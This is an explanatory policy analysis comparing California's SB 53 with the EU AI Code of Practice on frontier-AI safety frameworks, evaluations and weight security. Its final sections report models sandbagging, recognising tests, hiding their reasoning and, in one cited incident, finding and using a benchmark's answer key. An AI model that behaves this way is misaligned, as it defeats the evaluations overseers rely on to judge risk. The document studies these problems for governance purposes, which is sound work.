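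The November 2025 version of METR's example framework illustrates measurable tiers for cyber offence. The first tier begins when a model can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The second begins at 40 hours. If a developer had only the eight-hour tier and its newest model reached it, the number of thresholds would still satisfy SB 53, but the EU Framework would be incomplete until the developer defined a higher one.

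The template's weapons tier is less suitable for joint use. It covers chemical or biological weapons that could cause more than 100 deaths, whereas California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A model that could help a novice kill 70 people might therefore pose a catastrophic risk in California but fall below the tier. The difference matters less in practice, because METR measures the tier by comparing a model's biology test scores with those of earlier models, and such tests cannot distinguish 70 deaths from 100. Still, a developer that adopts the tier for California should lower the 100-death threshold.

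METR also leaves radiological and nuclear weapons out of this tier, arguing that a dirty bomb would kill relatively few people and that AI can't overcome the difficulty of getting nuclear material. Those reasons may justify a low risk estimate, but both regimes name these weapons, so it is safer to keep them in the framework and give the reasons there.

Both regimes tie mitigations to the thresholds. The EU Framework must describe in advance the safety and security measures that each tier would require, including tiers no model has reached. California's wording is looser. It refers to mitigations "based on the results of assessments", so a developer could probably describe how it will choose safeguards after testing. For its first cyber tier, METR's template specifies identity checks on customers who want advanced hacking functions, monitoring for criminal use, and filters on the model's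 inputs and outputs. Commitment 5 of the Code also requires safeguards to withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaking (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

A California framework must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Measure 4.2 of the Code goes further by letting a signatory proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. The Measure also applies to development, which California's requirement does not mention. If a company discovers halfway through training that its model has passed a tier, the Code requires it to decide whether to continue. In California, the company can wait to do the review until it wants to deploy the model or use it extensively internally.

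The Legislature did not define "extensively". Two thousand engineers who write most of their code with a model are probably using it extensively, while ten researchers who try it for a week probably are not. The Code applies to any use, so a joint framework can avoid the problem by requiring a review of every model before staff outside the development team get access.

### Outside parties, governance and incidents

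SB 53's fifth topic is the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. A developer that wrote "we consult outside experts when our safety team finds it useful" would have described an approach, though a thin one. That would not be enough for a signatory to the Code, which requires independent external evaluation for each systemic risk, with only two exceptions.

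On governance, California requires a description of internal practices that ensure the company carries out the rest of its framework. The Code divides the work into four responsibilities and presumes that a signatory has allocated them properly if, as appropriate for the risks:

- a board committee or independent body oversees risk management;
- the executives who run research or products own the risks that their work creates;
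- another executive, with no responsibility for that work, supports and monitors them;
- an internal audit function or similar party reports to the board on whether the system is adequate.

A company whose head of research also runs the risk team can describe this arrangement in its California framework and comply with that framework. In the EU, the company loses the benefit of the presumption and must show in some other way that the arrangement suits its structure. That could be hard, because every signatory must promote a healthy risk culture, and one example in Measure 8.3 is that staff who assess risk are sufficiently independent. Smaller signatories have simpler rules and may, for example, give oversight to one board member instead of a committee.

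California requires the framework to cover both identifying incidents and responding to them. The Code directs signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers, incident databases and reports from their own users. A company can use one procedure to find and investigate incidents under both regimes, but it has to sort them by two different definitions and meet different deadlines.

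### Protecting the weights

SB 53's seventh topic is the developer's practices for protecting unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The statute doesn't specify a particular attacker to defend against or a control the developer must use. A company could write: "Only staff who need the weights can reach them. We encrypt stored copies, and our security team investigates unusual transfers." This short answer describes practices against both insiders and outsiders, and the company must follow them once it publishes the answer.

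Measure 6.1 of the Code requires signatories to define a *Security Goal* that states which threats their security must withstand. At a minimum, the goal must include *non-state external threats*, which the glossary defines as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The budget suggests a well-organised criminal group more than an intelligence service.

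The goal must also cover insiders, including senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have been hired as staff, and AI models. The Code does not name foreign governments, but implicitly includes them among "other expected threat actors". A signatory could hardly exclude a government that would clearly want to steal its model, but the Code does not describe how strong such an attacker would be.

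Appendix 4 then lists controls in five groups.

| What the signatory protects | Examples of listed controls |
|---|---|
| The company's systems in general | Multi-factor authentication, email filtering, rules for portable devices, regular software updates |
| Unreleased weights | A register of every device and place that holds a copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption of at least 256-bit strength, restricted entry to data centres |
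| Software through which people or programs reach the weights | Explicit permission for each person and program, which the signatory rechecks at least every six months; security reviews of the code; limits on the rate of output |
| Weights and training, against insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolated environments for running models, checks of training data for tampering |
| Confidence that the security works | Simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, integrity tests of staff, a team that responds to alerts |

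Each entry in the appendix pairs an objective with a standard way to reach it. A signatory may use a different method that reaches the same objective, but must justify the choice in its Model Report. For example, the Code lists keeping encryption keys in a Trusted Platform Module, a dedicated security chip. A company that keeps its keys on other tamper-resistant hardware could comply by explaining why this protects the weights equally well.

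The two-sentence California statement above would fall well short in the EU. It doesn't identify the attackers, so a reader cannot judge whether access limits and encryption would stop ten professionals with a million euros. It also doesn't describe what would change as models become more capable, whereas the EU Framework must describe security mitigations for each tier. The Code does let a signatory introduce the controls in stages as capabilities grow.

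California's topic is wider in one respect, because SB 53 lacks Commitment 6's exemption for models that are less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. If a company is still selling a two-year-old model when somebody releases the weights of a better one, Commitment 6 no longer requires the company to protect the old model, because a thief could get more from the free download. The practices in the California framework still apply to the old model's weights as long as they remain unreleased, unless the company has written the framework to exclude them.

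It is also unclear whether a model that tries to copy itself out of the company counts as one of the statute's "internal or external parties". The uncertainty makes little difference to a developer, because the tenth topic requires it to address models that get around oversight.

METR bases its own security commitment on a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND. The August 2025 template committed a company to "strong" security for frontier models. The November version commits it to at least SL3, which METR describes as protection against most malicious attackers, and SL4, against sophisticated state attackers, before work begins on a model in the second cyber tier. METR adds that nobody has yet developed the measures for SL4 and above. A company that copied this text into its California framework might therefore have to stop at that tier or break its commitment. That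 may be the right policy for such a dangerous model, but the company should understand this consequence before adopting the text.

### Internal use

The Code covers California's tenth topic, catastrophic risk from internal use, in several provisions. Measure 1.1 brings models in internal use into the EU Framework, Measure 4.2 applies to the decision to use a model, and Appendix 4.4 deals with sabotage by models.

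It is less clear how far EU duties cover models that a company uses only internally. In its template, METR relies on Commission guidelines that treat all later versions from one large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training) as the same model. On this reading, if a company releases a model in March and its engineers are using a more heavily trained version by June, EU duties extend to the June version even though customers cannot buy it. METR's argument does not cover a model from a new pre-training run if the company has not released that model in any form. The California framework must cover both the internal June version and the unreleased model if they are above the computing threshold, so a joint document should use California's scope.

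### What only the EU Framework needs

The Code requires four things of the document that are not on California's list:

- *Trigger points.* The signatory describes and justifies the points at which it will run lighter tests, often automated, between full assessments. METR's template sets one at each doubling of effective compute (training computation adjusted for better methods), one after each later phase of training, and others before the model gets new tools or new teams get access to it.
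- *Justified acceptance criteria.* A California developer describes its thresholds. A signatory must also argue that by applying them it keeps each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.
- *Forecasts.* For each risk with tiers, the signatory estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached.
- *Outside input.* The signatory describes whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and by what process. This is separate from the work of external evaluators, and a company may answer that nobody outside has any influence.

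The argument about overall risk is probably the hardest of these to write. A company may have good reasons to accept each of four risks but no method for adding them up. METR's August template offered several examples, including a 10% annual cap on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In November METR removed this and one other example because they appeared not to comply with the Code. It kept a suggestion from the US standards agency NIST to combine the likelihood and impact of each risk. A company could start from that, but it would still have to justify its conclusion about overall risk.

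Forecasts are easier to write and help a company plan. The Code accepts time ranges or probability distributions, as long as the signatory states its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, which a company might fill in for cyber offence with 4, 10 and 24 months. If it needs a year to build the security that the next tier requires, it is more likely than not to be late under this forecast, so it should start at once or plan to slow down. California does not require forecasts, and publishing them would give competitors a view of the company's schedule, so it may prefer to include them only in the version for the AI Office.

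### What only California's framework needs

The first topic that California requires the framework to cover is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Code requires more in substance, because the EU Framework must be state of the art, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. But the Framework does not have to list the standards the signatory has used. The closest requirement is that the Model Report must describe how far the signatory's security measures align with international standards or other guidance.

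METR's template fills the gap with a list that includes NIST's guidance on managing misuse of AI models, TIBER-EU (a European scheme for simulated cyberattacks), practices from other developers' published documents, and the AI Act and the Code. Including the Act and the Code is a sensible shortcut, since a signatory can truthfully tell California that it follows a detailed European code.

The template also commits the developer to "meet and exceed any future standards and best practices" relevant to the framework. METR derives this from the Code's requirement for a state-of-the-art document. In a California framework, this commitment would be reckless because it would bind the company to standards that nobody has written yet and that may conflict with one another. It would be enough to promise a yearly review of new standards, with reasons for adopting or rejecting each.

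The other requirement unique to California is a test for when a model is "substantially modified". The Legislature let developers choose the test. One company might set a threshold, such as further training that uses more than 5% of the original computation. Another might count any change that measurably increases a dangerous capability.

These tests can give opposite results. A company might connect an existing model to a web browser and let it spend ten times as long on each problem. Because the company has done no further training, it has not modified the model under the first test, but it may well have modified it substantially under the second if the model can now complete attacks that it couldn't before.

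METR's template takes its answer from Measure 7.6, which requires a signatory to update its Model Report when something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting the risk. The Measure's examples include further training, new tools and more computation during use, so the browser case would count if it changed the risk. The company can then use one test for both regimes, based on changes in risk rather than the method of training.

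The test borrowed from Measure 7.6 needs some editing. The measure also covers events that do not change the model, such as an incident with a similar model at another company or the publication of a better testing method, and these are not modifications. The test would require no new transparency report if a company retrained a model so heavily that users regarded it as a new product, but its risks stayed the same. The Attorney General might object that such a model is substantially modified in the ordinary sense of the words. To be safe, a developer could add that it will always treat retraining above a stated size as a substantial modification.

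### Adopting the first framework

A signatory must have "confirmed" its first Framework, meaning approved it through the company's own procedure, no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that its model meets the conditions for systemic risk. Confirmation must also come at least two weeks before the signatory places the model on the market. The signatory must give the AI Office access to the unredacted text within five business days of confirmation.

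If a company notifies the Commission on 6 September 2027 and plans to release its model on 11 October, it must meet two deadlines for approving its Framework. It must approve the Framework within four weeks of the notification, which is by 4 October, and at least two weeks before the release, which is by 27 September. The earlier date therefore applies. If the company approves the Framework on 27 September, the AI Office must have access to it by 4 October. Postponing the release to December would move the approval deadline only to 4 October, because the four-week limit would still apply.

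Section 22757.12 has no grace period for a first framework. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 needs a published framework from 1 January 2027. The developer would be wise to have one ready before then, even if it has no release planned.

### Keeping it up to date

| | California framework | EU Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months, counted from placing the model on the market |
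| Earlier review | According to criteria that the developer sets itself | When the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will undermine, the Framework's adequacy or its own adherence |
| Matter of the review | Not specified | Adequacy for present models and for the next 12 months; adherence, including every lapse and the reasons for it |
| Record of changes | A justification for each material modification | For every update, a changelog of how and why, a version number and a date |
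| Recipient | The public, within 30 days of a material modification | The AI Office, within five business days of confirmation |

A company can meet both annual duties with one review if it follows the European list of contents and finishes by the earlier deadline. It can also use one explanation of each change for both. For example, if it changes its second cyber tier from 40 hours to 60, it must explain why in the European changelog, and the same passage can serve as California's justification. It must send the new text to the AI Office within about a week and publish it within a month. If it only corrects the name of a committee, it must still add a changelog entry and give the AI Office access, but California does not require a justification because the change is not material.

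The bigger difference concerns changes that weaken the framework. Under section 22757.12, a developer may lower its standards if it publishes the new text and its reasons. For example, it could justify dropping a safeguard by saying that competitors have released similar models without it. The same change could breach the Code even if the developer recorded it candidly in the changelog, because the Framework must remain state of the art and the signatory must still be able to show that its risks are acceptable.

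In the European review of adherence, a signatory must record each departure from its framework and plan how to prevent another. If the same document is its California framework, each departure may also violate SB 53, which requires a developer to comply with the framework it has published. The Code does not require the signatory to publish this assessment or routinely send it to the AI Office, but the record exists. It is better for the framework to state which commitments are firm and which are aims, and to provide a procedure for exceptions, than to make commitments so vague that the company can hardly break them.

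According to METR, New York's RAISE Act will require a more detailed framework than SB 53 does, starting on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will require an annual outside audit of whether each large developer has followed its framework, starting in 2028. The European adherence review would be good preparation for that audit.

### METR's combined text

METR first published its example framework in April 2025, based on the third draft of the Code. The August 2025 version followed the final Code and did not draw on SB 53. The November version, published about two months after Newsom signed SB 53, draws on both. It uses colours to mark which regime each passage comes from, and it adds 92 footnotes. The footnotes cite the Measure or subsection behind individual sentences, so a drafter can see fairly quickly why a given commitment is there.

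Much of the combined text comes from the Code and also answers California's topics. METR notes this overlap in footnotes to the passages on tiers, mitigations, the decision to proceed and weight security. This suggests that a good EU Framework already covers most of California's list. Freshfields similarly called companies that already comply with the EU's rules for general-purpose models "well-positioned" for SB 53.

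METR had to write new text where California's requirements differ from the EU Code's. It added the list of standards and made murder, assault, extortion and theft a consideration in choosing which risks to assess. The section on incidents now combines the deadlines of both regimes.

The largest addition is a section on internal use, with a report every three months. SB 53 requires summaries of the company's assessments of risk from internal use but does not specify their contents, so METR proposed an outline covering four dangers: theft of the model, secret misuse by employees, models that pursue unintended goals, and AI research that speeds up beyond the company's ability to oversee it. The suggested evidence includes the number of staff who can access the weights, the permissions models have inside the company, and the share of computing power used for projects kept secret within the company.

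Here the combined text commits the developer to more than either regime requires. METR's imaginary developer sends the quarterly report to the AI Office as well as to Cal OES, although the Code does not require quarterly reports. It also publishes its whole framework, apart from permitted redactions, whereas the Code requires it to publish at most a summary. Merging two sets of rules tends to have this effect, because the simplest way to reconcile two duties is to commit to the stricter one under both regimes.

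METR also changed its view of some dangers in the revision. In August, a model reached METR's tier for automated AI research if it could complete, half of the time, machine-learning projects that take an expert at least eight hours. In November, METR raised the figure to 40 hours and kept an alternative test of whether the model more than doubles researchers' speed. It also gave its tier for sabotage by models concrete signs to look for, such as reasoning that the model hides or obscures. These changes came from METR's own work on what models can do, not from either law. Tiers go out of date quickly, so a company that copied the November figures now would first have to check them against its current models.

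METR warns that its template may not fully comply with either regime and says it does not believe the template is state of the art. The second warning matters more for a signatory to the Code, because Commitment 1 requires a state-of-the-art framework. The template also leaves blanks for a company to fill in using its own judgement, including the reasons for its trigger points, its forecasts and the whole tier for harmful manipulation. The Code requires signatories to include the manipulation tier, but SB 53 does not.

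## How models must be evaluated and when a developer must hold back

The Code and SB 53 differ most on how models must be evaluated and when a developer must hold back. A framework describes how a company intends to evaluate its models. The Code also sets standards for the tests, the people who run them and the decision that follows, while SB 53 leaves these to the developer.

### From a list of risks to an estimate

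Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a signatory must complete a full assessment before it places a model on the market. It must assess the model again when something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, though it may reuse any part of the earlier work that still applies.

The assessment starts from the signatory's list of risks. For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios describing how the harm could come about. One scenario might involve two people with little scientific training who use the model to obtain, grow and release a known pathogen. The Code does not fix the number or length of scenarios, but they matter because the tests must later match the skill of the misusers they describe. Campos (2025) observed in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that companies other than Meta had almost never published their scenarios, so outsiders could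 not tell what a company's thresholds were based on.

The signatory next gathers information that is not specific to the model, from sources such as scientific literature, incident databases, forecasts and expert interviews. This information shapes the model evaluations, which must be at least state of the art. The evaluations examine the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do), its affordances (the tools and access it has) and its effects. The signatory can choose methods such as question sets, practical tasks, simulated attacks and *human uplift studies*, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. Some of the testing must be open-ended so that it can reveal unexpected behaviour.

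A model's test score, such as 80% on a set of virology questions, does not by itself measure risk, because an attacker also needs money, materials, equipment and time. In *risk modelling*, the signatory sets out the whole path from the model to the harm and works out how much difference the model's help would make. It then estimates the probability and severity of the harm. Campos gave the example of an estimated 1% to 10% chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. The Code also allows estimates in words, such as "moderate", so a cautious company can avoid publishing or even writing down a number. It would still have to show that its estimation method was state of the art.

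Estimating the actual risk was new to most companies. Henry Papadatos writes in *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that companies typically compared test results with capability thresholds instead.

After release, a signatory must monitor the model in use. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one the signatory has already assessed. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules of conduct, and can ordinarily delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. SB 53 has no equivalent access requirement.

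### Standards for the tests

Appendix 3 of the Code applies to the evaluations in a full assessment, but not to the lighter tests between assessments. It requires three qualities:

- *Internal validity*: the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting. A signatory can show this with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the test questions were not in the training data.
- *External validity*: the results are a reasonable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. The signatory can document how the test conditions differ from real ones.
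- *Reproducibility*: other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

Suppose a company asks its model 30 virology questions, once each, and reports a score of 60%. With so few questions, the model's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. The score is also weak evidence of whether the model could help someone whose cell cultures keep dying. If the company does not keep its prompts and settings, nobody can repeat the test.

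The evaluators must also bring out the model's full ability, which the Code calls *elicitation*. They must minimise the risk that weak prompts or missing tools make the model look less capable than it is, and the risk that the model deceives them, for instance by *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming). At a minimum, their methods must match those of the misusers in the scenario, and the model must have the kind of tools it will have in ordinary use.

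If a model completes a cyberattack in 5% of independent attempts, a company that tries once will probably see it fail, but a criminal who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. A test in which the model refuses also reveals little about what attackers could do with it if they can retrain it to remove its refusals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared Appendix 3.2 with practices that eight companies had reported, including flexible limits on how long the model could work in cyber tests and scoring over five attempts in weapons tests.

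A company must test its safeguards as well as its models, and the more it relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test it. Suppose a model can give dangerous biological advice, and the company considers it acceptable to release only because a filter blocks such requests. The company must then have people attack the filter and consider whether it will still work as attackers adapt.

The evaluation team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the subject. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, authorship of a recognised evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. Where appropriate, the team gets access to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it works), its written reasoning and a version with few or no safeguards. The team also needs enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business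 days as appropriate for most risks and methods. A laboratory study would take longer, but because the figure is guidance, a signatory could justify a shorter period for a familiar automated test.

Independent external evaluators must also test the model for each systemic risk. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. A fee for one contract does not obviously make an evaluator dependent, but a firm that earns most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting the definition of independence.

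A signatory can do without external evaluators in either of two cases, one of which is that it tried and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the candidates it found. It must then count the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other case is a model that is *similarly safe or safer* than a reference model. The reference model must have completed the full process, with a Model Report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The signatory must know the reference model well and have no reason to believe its risks are unacceptable. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and have no known feature that materially increases the risk. It must also score no higher on suitable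 benchmarks, except by a negligible margin or through a minor gain that is harmless. As Campos explained, a company that trains a large model and two smaller ones together can concentrate its effort on the large one. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

### The least a California framework must contain

A large frontier developer could cover SB 53's topics of thresholds, mitigations, review and outside assessment in a few sentences:

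> Before release, our safety team asks each model 100 questions about weapons, hacking and autonomous action. If the model answers more than 80 correctly, we treat it as capable of posing a catastrophic risk and add the filters the team considers adequate. The head of research reviews the results before deciding whether to release the model or use it extensively within the company. We do not currently use outside evaluators.

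The last sentence is the most doubtful. The statute lists "using third parties" as a topic, so the Attorney General could argue that a developer must have some approach to using them. But the law does not expressly require outside evaluation, and a company that honestly says it uses none has arguably described its approach.

| Step in the Code | Nearest wording from the California Legislature | What this framework leaves out |
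|---|---|---|
| Scenarios and risk modelling | None | Any account of how harm would occur |
| Model evaluations | "Defining and assessing thresholds" | Repeated runs, realistic conditions, reproducibility |
| Elicitation | None | Tools, repeated attempts, versions without refusals |
| Estimate of risk | Capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk" | Probability and number of victims |
| Tests of safeguards | "Adequacy of mitigations" | Attacks on the filters |
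| Qualified teams and time | None | Qualifications, access, minimum period |
| External evaluators | "Using third parties" | Any outside evaluation |
| Safety margin | None | Any allowance for error |
| Acceptance decision | A review "as part of the decision to deploy" | A level of risk that prevents release |

SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A statement of good intentions with no procedure would not meet this definition. The Legislature also found that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but a finding does not create a duty to run a particular test.

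The thin framework is still binding. If a model answers 81 questions correctly and the company releases it without filters, the company has broken its own framework and therefore the law. The framework is also public, so customers, journalists and legislators can see how little the company has promised. Companies that care what those readers think may well write better frameworks than the statute requires, but public scrutiny won't move the others.

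### When the developer must hold back

Once a signatory has estimated a risk, it compares the result with the acceptance criteria in its EU Framework and adds a safety margin. The Code does not specify the size of the margin, but requires it to allow for errors in the assessment (such as poor elicitation), improvements in the model after testing, and safeguards that fail.

For example, a company might set a tier at hacking tasks that take a human expert 40 hours. Its new model can only manage 32-hour tasks, but its earlier models improved by about 30% in the months after release as users built better tools around them. If the new model improved by the same amount, it would manage 41.6-hour tasks, so the company should treat it as having reached the tier.

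If any single risk, or the overall risk, is unacceptable or foreseeably will be soon, Measure 4.2 requires the company to reduce it before proceeding. Depending on the case, the company may have to improve its safeguards, restrict the release, withhold the model or recall one already on sale. It must then repeat the assessment.

SB 53 requires a developer only to describe its review process and follow it. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. A developer could estimate a 5% annual chance of catastrophe, review the estimate as its framework describes, and release the model without violating SB 53, as long as the framework doesn't prohibit the release and the developer is truthful about it.

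The European rule is stricter, but it depends on criteria that each signatory writes for itself. Papadatos concedes this in the AI Frontiers article and contrasts it with aviation, where the US regulator sets the acceptable rate at less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. A signatory must justify its criteria to the AI Office, which can reject lax ones but has no official figure to judge them against.

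Even so, Measure 4.2 can change what companies do. Campos read it as ruling out an option in Anthropic's policy at the time, which let the company reach a capability threshold with temporary safeguards if the planned ones were not ready. That reading seems right when the temporary safeguards leave the risk unacceptable, but the Code allows temporary safeguards that reduce the risk enough.

The Measure also affects who makes the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its safety advisory group's recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. To comply with SB 53, OpenAI would only need to describe that arrangement and follow it. Under the Code, leaders may also overrule their advisers, but only if they can show that the risk meets the acceptance criteria, and the commercial value of a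 prompt release does not count towards that.

### One study under both regimes

Suppose a company subject to both regimes wants to know whether its new model would help novices make a dangerous virus. It cannot let them try, so it chooses a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills.

The cheapest plan is to ask 20 volunteers to write out a procedure in one afternoon, half of them using the public version of the model. This study would not meet Appendix 3 because the groups are too small, a written plan does not show that someone can do the work, and the public version refuses many questions that a determined misuser would find a way to get answered. In California, the company could run this study if its framework described it, or run no study.

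For the EU, the company needs something more like a six-week randomized trial in a real laboratory. It randomly assigns 60 novices to use the internet alone and 60 to use the internet and a version of the model without refusals or filters. A virologist and a statistician design the study, and the people who judge the results do not know who had the model. Independent evaluators must also run their own tests of the same risk, though the Code does not require them to repeat this study. If the company spends 20 business days on a public call for evaluators, 30 on the study and 20 on the outside tests, one after another, it needs 14 weeks, or less if it runs some of the work in parallel.

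Before the study begins, the company has defined a tier in its framework that a model reaches if it at least doubles novices' success rate on the task. As part of its safety margin, the company has also promised to use the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

Nine of the 60 people without the model succeed (15%), compared with 15 of the 60 with it (25%). The success rate is 1.67 times as high with the model, but the confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.5, so the model might slightly hinder novices or more than triple their success rate. The difference isn't statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the model doesn't help. With groups of this size, the study had only about an even chance of detecting a true doubling from 15% to 30%. It would have needed about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance.

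The company must also turn the result into an estimate of harm. Suppose it assumes that untrained groups make ten serious attempts a year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success without the model. That gives one successful attack every 100 years. If the ratio from the laboratory applied to the whole plot, the model would raise the rate to one attack every 60 years on the central estimate, or one every 29 years at the upper end. With 2,000 deaths per attack, expected deaths would rise from 20 a year to 33 or 70. The company would have to defend the assumption that the ratio applies to the whole plot, which is the weakest one because an attacker must also obtain and release the pathogen.

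Under its own rule, the company must treat the tier as reached, because 3.5 is more than 2. A larger study probably would not change this, because if the true ratio is 1.67, excluding a doubling would take roughly 1,000 people in each group. Adding safeguards and having outside experts attack them is more practical. If the experts obtain the forbidden help in 12 of 40 attempts, the company has to improve the safeguards and reassess the risk. If they later succeed in only 1 of 400, the company may have a good argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, in which case it can release the model.

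In California, the consequences depend on what the company has written:

- If its framework relies only on a quiz, the law does not attach any consequence to the laboratory result.
- If its framework compares the measured ratio with the threshold, 1.67 is below 2 and the company can release the model without further safeguards.
- If it uses its European text for both regimes, it must add the safeguards described there, and a release without them would violate SB 53.

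The company could not safely announce in any of these cases that the study had proved the model gives novices no help. That statement would be misleading about catastrophic risk and, with an interval reaching 3.5, hard to defend as reasonable. The summary of results that the company publishes for each model must meet the same standard of accuracy.

Real studies have had the same trouble with precision. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The models had no safety classifiers enabled. Four of the 77 people with model access completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that the models raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range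 from 0.74 to 2.62. Even with this much larger study, the models would count as reaching the tier under the invented company's rule. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a smaller pilot with ChatGPT o1, could not produce statistically significant results.

The choice of task also affects the result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without. The two studies used different measures, so their figures are not directly comparable. Even so, SB 53 lets a company that wants a reassuring result choose the kind of study more likely to produce one. A signatory to the Code would have to explain why its task is a good guide to the real danger. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working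 alone often did better than novices using them, so a study of inexperienced users can understate what a more skilled misuser would get from the same model.

These trials measured older models. According to the *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical backgrounds significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It now asks whether those models could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, which is harder to test because there are few experts and their projects are long.

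### The dispute over prescribed evaluation

Supporters of prescribed standards argue that companies left to themselves test unevenly. Campos pointed out that Google released Gemini 2.5 long before publishing its system card (the document that reports a model's test results), and that OpenAI made o3 available inside another product before publishing its card. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies had finished their tests in time. He also argued that requiring developers to use external evaluators strengthens the evaluators' position, because a developer can otherwise stop working with one that criticizes it. Papadatos likewise argues that companies should not judge their own work.

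A leading company can meet these standards. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes attempts by experts to misuse the model and a trial of whether it helps people write virology protocols. Yet the review of Mythos 5.1 urged the company to run more studies with human participants and to arrange independent risk assessments. SB 53 leaves both to the company's discretion.

Opponents reply that testing changes too quickly for rules. Their best example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that the model achieved a 427-fold speedup on a task with a 100-fold threshold, and that Anthropic's conclusion about its autonomy rested mainly on impressions and a survey of 16 employees. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1* argues that capabilities had outrun the company's formal tests. *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, says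 that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. A signatory that prefers this approach must still maintain the measurable tiers the Code requires.

This objection is stronger against tiers than against Appendix 3. Large samples and realistic conditions do not go out of date when a model improves, and the Code does not require any particular benchmark. A signatory's evaluations must be state of the art, so it has to find a better test when every new model passes the old one. A developer bound only by SB 53 can keep the old test as long as its framework describes it.

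But The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the Act and the Code leave open what makes a practice "state of the art" and how to settle competing claims. It proposes that the AI Office judge new methods by whether companies can adopt them, whether the benefit justifies the burden and whether independent experts can verify the claims, and that it keep a register of the results. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) similarly criticises the Code for giving too little practical guidance. Campos guessed that a good new method might become an expectation within 8 to 12 months. A company developing a model in the meantime has to guess which methods the regulator will accept, so vagueness is a stronger complaint about the Code than rigidity.

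A deeper objection is that no amount of behavioural testing can support some of the conclusions regulators want. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that a model that hides a harmful objective during testing produces the same test record as a model without one. They accept that tests can show a capability is present, but object to using them to claim that something is absent, such as hidden objectives.

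Evidence is growing that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and newer models from each leading company did better than older ones. Because the researchers asked the models to tell the two apart, the results do not show how often models do so unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

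*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on those questions. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which web-research benchmark it was probably taking, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a software benchmark, but in under 1% of real conversations. In work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed the model's reasoning about its situation. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that Apollo could not obtain meaningful results on Opus 4.6 because the model recognised too many tests.

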